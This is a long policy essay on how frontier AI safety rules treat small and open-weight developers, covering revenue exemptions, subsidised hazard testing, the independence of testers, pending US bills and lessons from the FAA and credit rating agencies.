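Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. The lasting effect is uncertain because regulators issued few fines that year and the researchers had no clean control group. But *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

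Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favoured large vendors because they offered a better product or less legal risk. An exemption for small vendors would not have changed that preference. Similarly, a bank may trust an exempt startup's model less than a tested one. The startup could therefore gain more from passing a test that somebody else paid for than from an exemption.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's harm. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, it estimates that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and reduced the number of new ones by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would have had value. In a survey of 650 German developers,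 one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that much of this decline came from Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps, which had begun at about the same time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, a natural comparison, had no similar drop. This criticism makes the figure of a third hard to rely on. The survey is better evidence that compliance costs removed some products, since developers reported their own reasons, but it does not show how many apps the law removed or whether small firms suffered most.

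An exemption that ends abruptly can lead firms to stay small, as it has under French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and send the government detailed information about its staff. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and far fewer just above. They estimated from the size of this distortion that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Small firms gained because they escaped the rules and paid lower wages. Workers lost most, and the most productive firms stayed smaller than they should have been.

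An AI startup near a revenue limit would face a similar choice. Suppose it makes a 20% profit on each extra dollar of revenue, and passing $500 million brings new duties costing $10 million a year. It would need another $50 million of revenue to cover them, so it might prefer staying at $500 million to growing to $540 million. A startup that doubles its revenue every year would pass through this range in weeks, so the limit would hardly affect it. The French rules did more lasting harm because most of their cost rose with every worker hired, whereas the cost of testing a model depends little on how many customers it has.

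### What existing laws exempt

Current exemptions differ both in who qualifies and in which duties they lift.

| Rule | Who gets lighter treatment | What they avoid | What they still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, counting affiliates | Safety framework, risk assessments, reports on internal use | Publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents |
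| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same group, while universities doing academic research are fully exempt | Safety protocols, fees that fund oversight | Publish a transparency report |
| EU AI Act | Developers of free, open-source models without systemic risk | Technical documentation | Publish a summary of training data, have a copyright policy |
| US framework of August 2026 | Open-weight models | Voluntary review before release | Nothing under the framework |

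California's SB 53 has an odd exemption for smaller frontier developers, which keeps some of the paperwork but drops the hazard assessment. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a startup that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. It does not have to assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, although that assessment matters more than the required disclosures if the startup publishes the weights.

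The exemption also helps few firms that are small in the ordinary sense. At $2 an hour for an A100 chip running at half speed, the assumption used earlier for the three strangers' retraining, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $360 million. A $3 million test would add less than 1% to that. Newer chips lower the price of training, but a company that can pay for a run this large can usually pay for the test too. At 10²⁴ operations, where training costs about $3.6 million, the same test would nearly double the total cost. Testing costs are therefore a serious problem for developers of small models, but most of those models are weak enough that a much cheaper test could clear them.

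*More on SB 53*, an essay written while the bill was before the legislature, points out that the law counts revenue from every kind of business. About 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, retailers and hospital systems. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would have the full set of duties, but could avoid them by licensing a model instead. The exemption may therefore slightly discourage large newcomers from competing with established AI developers.

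New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Lawmakers replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test before the law was due to take effect in January 2027. The change makes it easier to comply with both states' laws, but it exempts startups that spend hundreds of millions on training before they have many customers. A spending test is better at identifying such companies, though it is no better than a revenue test at identifying dangerous models.

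The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, whatever the developer's size. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which even small developers must evaluate. This is closer to the right division because it reduces paperwork without exempting models considered seriously dangerous, although the Act still identifies those models mainly by training compute.

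Developers that charge for an open-source model also lose the exemption, as Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. Companies with other income can meet this condition more easily. Meta can give a model away and earn its money from advertising, while a startup may have nothing else to sell.

### How developers respond to an exemption for openness

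Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when such an exemption would persuade a developer to open its AI model. In it, a "generalist" develops a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" fine-tunes it for a particular use. They first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then chooses a degree of openness between 0 and 1, where 1 means everything is public and free of restrictions, and the specialist decides how much to improve the AI model.

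The regulator sets the degree of openness, θ, at which a model counts as open source. A strict definition means a high θ. Singapore's framework, for example, expects an open-source developer to provide everything needed to retrain the model from scratch. A generalist that stays below θ pays a regulatory cost, *p*. It prefers opening the model as far as θ to keeping it closed if

*p* > θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − *c*) × α₁].

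α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning, and α₁ is its performance afterwards. In this simplified setup, performance also determines the revenue and the cost of documenting and releasing the model. The generalist's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, its reputational gain from openness is ε, and *c* is the cost of hosting. The right-hand side is the net cost of opening the model, which is the cost of documentation and release plus the revenue given up, minus the reputational gain and the savings on hosting.

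For illustration, let θ be 0.2, δ 0.5, ε 0.15 and *c* 0.01, and ignore any improvement from fine-tuning. A generalist opens a model with a performance of 1 if the regulatory cost of keeping it closed is above about 0.27. For a model with a performance of 5, that cost must be above 1.34. The same exemption can therefore persuade the developer of a modest model to open it but not the developer of a strong one.

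Qiu and colleagues find that, for weak models, the right combination of cost and threshold can leave both players better off, because the specialist improves a model that would otherwise have stayed closed. For stronger models, they find that openness mostly shifts income from the generalist to the specialist. If the threshold is too high, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays, so both players lose and nobody gets a more open model. If the cost is also too high, the generalist withdraws the model from the market.

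This is useful for judging an exemption from paperwork, but as its creators acknowledge, it leaves out safety risks and competition between several developers of general-purpose models, so it cannot show whether a rule protects incumbents. It does suggest that leading closed developers would treat the cost of the documentation Europe requires as a business expense. A release restriction instead burdens developers that choose to open their models, since they must pay or wait to do so.

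An exemption for openness can also benefit a company that already leads. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an incumbent that sells a model to a company which adapts it for users and learns from doing so. Some of that learning is useful only with the incumbent's model. When this effect is strong enough, the incumbent can be more open without losing its customer, which has become too experienced with the model to switch. In that case, openness does not show that the developer needs protection from larger rivals.

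### Exempting weak models instead of small firms

A capability exemption would cover any model that scores low enough on tests for dangerous abilities, whoever developed it. Reflection AI, an American open-weight startup, reportedly asked for something like this at a meeting on June 9, 2026, about the government's review programme. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) quotes news coverage in which one unnamed person said Reflection's representative argued that open-source models should be exempt based on their capabilities. The coverage it quotes does not specify what level the company had in mind.

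The request suited Reflection, which had not released a public model as of July and was likely to start behind the Chinese leaders. But unlike an exemption based on revenue, this kind ends once a developer's models become dangerous, even if the developer still earns little. The August framework went further than the reported request by exempting open-weight models altogether. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that officials might still review such models after a breakthrough in their capabilities, which would bring the policy closer to what Reflection wanted.

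Anthropic's July proposal combined capability tests with relief for smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but adds that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. The law would need to say clearly that a small developer loses its exemption if its model turns out to be highly capable. Otherwise, the developer's size would exempt a model that the safety test would restrict.

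The short first test proposed earlier makes this affordable. Suppose small developers submit 100 models in a year, the first test costs $20,000 per model, and five models do well enough on dangerous tasks to need the full $3 million test. The first tests would cost $2 million and the full tests $15 million, for a total of $17 million, compared with $300 million for fully testing all 100 models.

The average cost per model is then $170,000, but the costs are unfairly distributed. Ninety-five developers pay $20,000 each, and five pay more than $3 million each. Those five have built the most capable models, so they are the startups most likely to challenge the incumbents. Exempting weak models protects hobbyists and ordinary small businesses, but it does little for a startup that has become good enough to compete with the leaders.

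### Dropping the paperwork and keeping the hazard test

A startup whose model needs a full test can still get relief from duties that do little to prevent a dangerous release. It could use a standard safety plan written by the regulator and file one short form instead of several reports. It would not need a compliance department or quarterly summaries for the board.

All developers should have to pass the same hazard test and keep the weights private until the test is over. A startup would also have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights before their release. SB 53 already requires all frontier developers to report such incidents, although they have to report theft of weights only if someone is hurt or killed. A small developer could reasonably get more help with the report, but a long delay would be dangerous because thieves can copy a model within hours.

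For open-weight models, this arrangement would reverse SB 53's exemption. Smaller developers would be exempt from most of the description and planning requirements but would have to find out whether their model was dangerous.

### Who should pay for the test

Public funding could remove most of the remaining cost. California has taken a small step with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that the California Assembly describes as supporting research and safety testing. New York's law offers a way to raise the money, since large developers will pay assessments that fund its oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither state has promised to pay for a startup's hazard tests, but a legislature could use assessments on large developers to fund public computing for those tests.

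A sliding charge would be fairer than giving free tests to every firm below a revenue limit. The regulator could cap a developer's yearly testing bill at 1% of its revenue or of the investment it had raised that year, whichever was larger. The startup with $30 million in revenue and no new investment would pay $300,000 of its $6 million bill, while a company with $600 million in revenue would pay the full $6 million. Between those revenue levels, each extra $1 million of revenue would add at most $10,000 to what a firm paid, so a firm would never gain by refusing to grow.

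If large developers paid for the rest, the cost to them would be small. Even the whole $17 million in the 100-model example would be 0.017% of their revenue if they earned $100 billion combined. They should have no influence over which models the money is used to test, or how.

Subsidised testing has other problems. Some developers would submit half-finished models to get free research, so the regulator might pay for only two full tests a year for each developer. There could also be too few good testers to meet demand. Even if the test is free, a startup with six months of money left can fail while it waits. The fixed deadlines suggested earlier for the regulator are therefore especially important to small firms.

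A testing subsidy does little to help a startup whose model fails the tests, because the startup then has to compete with the incumbents in selling closed access. A government could reduce the startup's loss by offering it secure hosting.

### People who modify someone else's model

A restriction also must not treat every hobbyist who adapts an open-weight model as a new developer. New York's law partly addresses this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The firm's earlier note, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), quotes the governor as saying that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model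 someone else had modified.

California's law is less clear. It counts the computing used in the original training run together with that used in any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". *More on SB 53* reads this as placing no duties on people who fine-tune somebody else's model. A reader commenting on the essay asks why the original run would not count towards the fine-tuner's total. If it did, a student fine-tuning on a laptop would be a frontier developer. *More on SB 53* also asks whether the original developer must update its published report when a stranger substantially changes the model. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who made the change or that it happened.

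A release restriction could require the original developer to test how its model behaves after hostile retraining, with no further obligations for changes that unaffiliated people make later. Someone who fine-tuned a cleared model to translate recipes would have no obligations either. A person or company that trained a model to find software vulnerabilities and planned to publish it would have to submit it for the first, cheap test.

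Malicious users would ignore this last duty, but it is worth having because a legitimate, well-funded company could take a weak, cleared model, add a large amount of reinforcement learning and end up with a dangerous one. Somebody should test the result before the company publishes the weights, whether the regulator calls it a modification or a new model.

### Subsidiaries, well-funded startups and universities

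SB 53's rule on affiliates stops Google from escaping the heavier duties by moving a model into a small subsidiary, but it covers only companies under common control. A large company might own 30% of a startup, supply its computers and hold the exclusive right to sell its model without legally controlling the startup. If the startup pays reduced fees, the large company gets much of the benefit. When deciding whether a startup counts as small, the regulator should include the revenue of any company that pays for most of the training or gets special rights to the model.

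The law leaves another gap because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A startup that earned $200 million last year and is earning $200 million a month now would remain exempt until January. The delay matters little if the exemption covers only forms and fees. But if it covers hazard tests, the startup could publish a dangerous model in November without testing it, seven weeks before the law treats the company as a large developer.

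Reflection shows why revenue is a poor measure of what a startup can afford. A newsletter by Caleb Meyer reported that the company had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that it would supply AI models to the US national laboratories. Such a company might earn well under $500 million and still be able to pay for a very thorough test. Under the sliding charge, Reflection's cap in the year it raised the money would be $20 million, so it would pay the full $6 million in the example.

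SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the law's definition of a large developer to cover "well-resourced" ones. The department could propose counting investment as well as revenue. That would bring the law closer to the spending test that New York dropped, but still exempt a university that trains a large model on donated computers.

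Universities have the strongest claim to relief from fees and paperwork, but they should face the same restrictions as everyone else on publishing dangerous models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, while California's SB 53 has no such provision. The New York exemption is reasonable for a law about safety plans and reports, but in a release restriction it would let a company avoid the rule by paying a university laboratory to train a model and publish it.

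Researchers can often do their work without publishing the weights. SB 53 does not treat a model as deployed when a developer shares it mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. A release restriction could use a similar rule to let universities share a restricted model with named colleagues on secure computers, even before the hazard test is complete. The model would still need to pass the test before the universities could make its weights public.

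## Who should set the threshold and run the tests?

Even if the government pays for a startup's hazard test, the startup still depends on whoever decides what counts as passing. Testers who hope to work for OpenAI or Anthropic may look harder for danger in a rival's open-weight model than in those companies' own models. Testers who answer to the White House may be lenient with companies it favours.

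Every type of body faces at least one of these pressures. The safest arrangement is probably one in which a public regulator sets the threshold and chooses the testers, a common fund pays them, and outsiders have a right to challenge the results. Each of the three main federal bills of late 2026 contains some of these features, but none clearly combines them all.

### What independence consists of

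Almost any tester can call itself independent, so it is more useful to ask questions whose answers outsiders can mostly check: who appoints its leaders, who pays for its work, who hires its staff when they leave, who supplies its technical knowledge and who can overrule it.

| | Civilian agency, such as CAISI | Security agency, such as the NSA | Private verification organisation | Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum |
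|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | The president or a cabinet secretary | The president | Its own board, subject to a government licence | Member companies |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees set by law | Taxpayers | Usually the developer it tests | Member companies |
| Who employs the staff next | Often AI developers | AI developers and defence contractors | Often the developers it has tested | Member companies |
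| Who supplies the knowledge | Its own staff, with much help from developers | Its own experts on attacks, with help from developers | Its own specialists, if developers give them access | Members' engineers |
| Who can overrule it | Its department, the president and the courts | The president and, more reluctantly, the courts | The agency that licenses it | Member companies |

Testers may be tempted to favor developers they hope to work for. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left to join companies they had rated. Before switching jobs, these analysts rated their future employers more favorably than other agencies did. Banning testers from joining a developer for a year or two after testing its models would weaken the temptation, but it would also make recruitment harder, because AI companies pay these specialists very well.

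A civilian agency can still be too close to industry. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Commerce relaxed controls on computer exports after the industry made its case informally, which suggests that the conflict matters in practice. Political pressure is a separate danger, since a single letter was enough to take Fable off the market in June.

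A security agency knows more about real attacks and may care less about any company's profits. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let one such agency, the Department of Homeland Security, order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That may make sense in an emergency, but secrecy makes a security agency a poor choice to set routine thresholds. A startup can't contest a threshold it isn't allowed to see, while a large company with cleared staff can at least find out whether its models cross it. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead put mandatory testing in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories but is civilian,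 so it might combine secret knowledge with more open rules.

Industry bodies have the worst incentives when they set rules for products that compete with their members' own. In 1980, the US National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its model electrical code. Many states and cities adopt that code as law. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel conduit maker immunity from competition law. By then, the lawsuit had taken most of the decade. An association of closed developers that set safety standards for open weights would face the same temptation to keep out a competitor, and an open-weight startup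 might not survive a lawsuit that long.

### The three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Private verification organisations, which would test or audit AI developers under a government licence, are central to two of the bills. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) argued in June that such organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

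| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act draft (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threshold | Congress sets the computing and size limits, and developers set risk thresholds under Commerce's minimum rules | The Commerce regulator, through its evaluation system | The government, through safety standards |
| Who tests | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
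| Who can block a release | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary |
| Open weights | Publishing weights can call for a new risk assessment | Publication would presumably need approval | Publication would presumably need a test first |
| Small developers | No verification below $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Approval applies to advanced models | Rules apply to frontier models |
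| Appeal | Ordinary court review of agency decisions | Ordinary court review | Ordinary court review, plus "due process" protections that the sponsors promise |

The entries on FRONTIER's limits come from the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Trahan released a revision in November, without Obernolte's formal support. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision sets a federal minimum for AI rules and also covers risks from AI systems that develop their own more powerful successors.

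The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would split the job of setting thresholds among four parties. Congress would set the cutoff for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. A new under secretary of commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary, would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Each large developer would choose its own thresholds for catastrophic risk within those requirements, and each verifier would propose the benchmarks for judging the plans. Leading developers would therefore have considerable influence over the standards they must meet. Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

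Under the bill, the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The under secretary would also have to take better algorithms into account, although these are a reason to lower it. By the figures that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published in December, most of the company's 2026 models fall below the threshold, and the under secretary could not bring models like them within the law. This limit spares small developers, but it also allows leading developers to fall outside the law as their methods improve.

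FRONTIER has two size tiers. A developer counts as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, counting affiliates. It would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. A developer counts as "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, and only these companies would face assessment by a licensed verifier. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one supporter argued that such limits let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

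They also leave large gaps. A developer must exceed both limits to count as large, so a company that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not qualify. The Act would also not cover the startup with the code model that can break into computers, because its training run was far too small. FRONTIER therefore keeps compliance costs from doing much to entrench incumbents, but it does this by leaving some potentially dangerous open-weight models untested.

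Where it applies, the bill sensibly lists the release of weights among the "substantial modifications" that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the developer has already sold access to the model.

The July text is less clear about whether the threshold could move. Help with making a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", so a model that anyone can already download might raise the baseline. But information that is already public is exempt only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that existing AI models do not count. The under secretary or a court would have to decide whether being no more dangerous than Kimi K3 should count in a new American model's favor.

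Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill goes further than FRONTIER because developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that private verification organisations would do the testing and the government would decide. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

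A licence of this kind covers both open and closed models, which is fairer than a rule about publication alone. But delays would still burden open-weight developers more, because a closed developer can sell its previous model while it waits for approval, whereas an open-weight developer may have nothing else that customers will pay for. The speed of approval would therefore matter as much as who runs the tests.

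Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft and is the only one of the three with current sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for some of the harm their models do to others. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but does not mention open weights.

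Public evaluators have a large advantage over private ones because they do not need a developer's repeat business. But an evaluator who spends years in the same company's office may come to see problems as its staff do, so the government should rotate evaluators between companies. It would also need enough evaluators, because public testing could still benefit the leading developers if the best evaluators went to Anthropic and Google while startups waited.

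The bill's timing is another weakness. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. For over a year, the secretary might be able to stop a model before there was a settled standard for its developer to meet. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June.

### The Senate, Massachusetts and the White House

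In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court. Unlike the three House and Schiff proposals, this bill would override state AI laws. The main dispute is who runs the tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wants a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

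More than a dozen public-interest groups took a similar position. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories asked for binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies, and for mandatory, independent audits.

If only companies whose models the government has blocked can sue, courts will hear complaints that a threshold is too strict, but not that it is too generous to a closed rival. Open-weight developers should therefore also be able to challenge a test that gave a competitor's safeguards undeserved credit.

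The leading companies disagree about testing too. The Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed would do more for safety than the weaker version that OpenAI backed, but it requires independent tests every six months, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford more easily than a smaller one. In Washington, however, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised the draft as much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Anthropic's two positions are hard to reconcile with a simple plan to burden competitors through testing, but they are a good reason for legislators to write their own text.

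The White House has acted without waiting for a law. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December, the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

A developer that arranges its own audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes this as a present problem, since AI safety claims rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. A short deadline for testing could make it worse. The few experienced evaluators would probably sign contracts with companies they already know, and their methods could become the national standard before any agency had checked them. New developers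 would then have to pass tests that were developed around the leading companies' products.

### The European arrangement

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can evaluate them itself or hire independent experts to do so. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the Office. The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, but it cannot restrict the model.

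The Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The scheme also gives outside scientists a formal way to start an inquiry, which is better than relying on tips from competitors. But it still depends on the Commission, a political body that also wants to promote European AI companies. The Commission might therefore treat a European open-weight developer such as Mistral more favorably than a Chinese one such as Moonshot.

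### What happened when regulators delegated

Anthropic proposed its own federal testing system in June, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The comparison is useful partly because of how the FAA failed. It has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, since it could never hire enough engineers to check everything. Flying became very safe under this arrangement. But the FAA gradually gave up more control, and by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was selecting and managing the employees who did the checking. About 1,500 Boeing staff did this work, overseen by an FAA office of about 45. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing.

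The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure. The software contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

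Boeing's representatives had the expertise, but the information did not reach the regulator because the people who had it depended on Boeing for their careers. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so making the representatives public employees would not have been enough to solve the problem. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve individual representatives and prohibited interference with their work. AI evaluators need the same protection, including a way to report directly to the regulator without their managers being able to block them.

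Credit ratings show what can go wrong even when the examiner is a separate company. Until the 1970s, investors paid the rating agencies. The agencies then began charging the companies and banks whose bonds they rated, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its business to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them. Faulty models and a national fall in house prices also contributed to the failure.

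Verification organisations will compete on accuracy only if their customers want accuracy, and a developer waiting to launch a product mostly wants to pass. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch, a third credit rating agency, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Advocates of verification organisations nonetheless expect competition to improve them. One advocate, Fathom, praises FRONTIER for licensing competing verifiers, letting them improve their methods and allowing the government to revoke a licence when their work fails.

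FRONTIER's July text includes some safeguards. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, disclose its funding and submit its methods for approval. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if catastrophic risk from models it had verified went uncontrolled, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Rating agencies faced no rules this strict before 2008. However, the government would revoke the licence only after a failure, when a dangerous model's weights may already be public.

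The verifier would also still depend on its clients. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the largest developers would have to hire the verifiers themselves. Suppose a verifier has two of these developers as clients, and each buys $10 million of assessments a year. Losing either would cost it half its revenue. The verifier would risk much less revenue by failing a small open-weight developer that bought a single $3 million test, and doing so would make it look strict.

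*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The state assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's ability to help design a pathogen.

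The same design would work for verification organisations. The regulator would assign one to each model, pay it from fees charged to developers and have a second team repeat some of the tests. A developer could object to a tester with a conflict of interest but could not choose a replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse, which would accredit and fund evaluators, is broadly similar.

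### If most of the experts work for the leading firms

The strongest practical objection to limiting developers' role is that they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology addresses this problem in a commentary on OpenAI's June proposal, which would have CAISI develop some of its test methods with the companies it tests. Khan notes that the government already has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' talent. It could acquire these, so joint development would close the gap quickly but isn't necessary. Khan also warns that a regulator that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with.

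Khan suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories, because a private industry of assessors would have to start from nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* similarly proposes that the government provide independent checks at first and hand the work to approved private bodies only if a healthy market develops. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests leading models, is evidence that a public body can recruit capable people.

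Proponents of private verification reasonably answer that government hiring is slow, salaries are low by the standards of AI companies, and a president can cut an agency's budget. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, adds that oversight now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. A mixed system could address both concerns. Public staff would run the tests that decide whether developers can publish weights, and assigned private specialists would help when the public staff are overstretched.

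Developers would still have to help with the tests, because they know things about their models that nobody else does. The law could require them to give testers full access to the model, explain how they trained it and lend engineers to help get its best performance. But the regulator should choose the tasks, keep some of them secret and interpret the scores. A company's engineers could report a broken test, but they should not decide whether the company has passed.

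Expertise in testing is also less concentrated for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, retrain it and learn how its safeguards fail, so universities and startups have had years of practice at the tests that matter most for a release restriction. A regulator that recruited only from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would miss these people and might adopt those companies' assumptions about openness.

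### A seat for open-weight developers

In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) proposed a more general defence against capture. They argued that a company and a regulator can both gain by cooperating, because the company fixes problems without a dispute and the regulator spends less on enforcement. But a regulator used to cooperating may start to overlook violations, and nobody outside the relationship will know.

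To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group that could see all the information available to the regulator, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and sue or prosecute under the same law. A company that wanted a favour would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. If the regulator ignored a violation, the group could enforce the law itself. Since a company might capture the group as well, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its position.

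Parts of this already exist elsewhere. In the Australian state of Victoria, workers elect safety representatives who can inspect their workplace, order people to stop dangerous work, and issue a notice telling the employer to correct a hazard. FRONTIER includes a weaker version, in which state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports about developers. The attorneys general have their own legal powers, but they do not represent the companies that a badly chosen threshold would shut out.

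Small open-weight developers and university researchers could elect a representative to fill that gap. The representative would see draft thresholds, test methods, the comparison with models already public and leading companies' comments, and would attend the regulator's meetings with those companies about the threshold. Such a representative would have been valuable when the three leading companies commented on the draft of the August framework. The representative could also demand that a doubtful test be repeated, and take the regulator to court if it ignored evidence that an equally capable model was already public.

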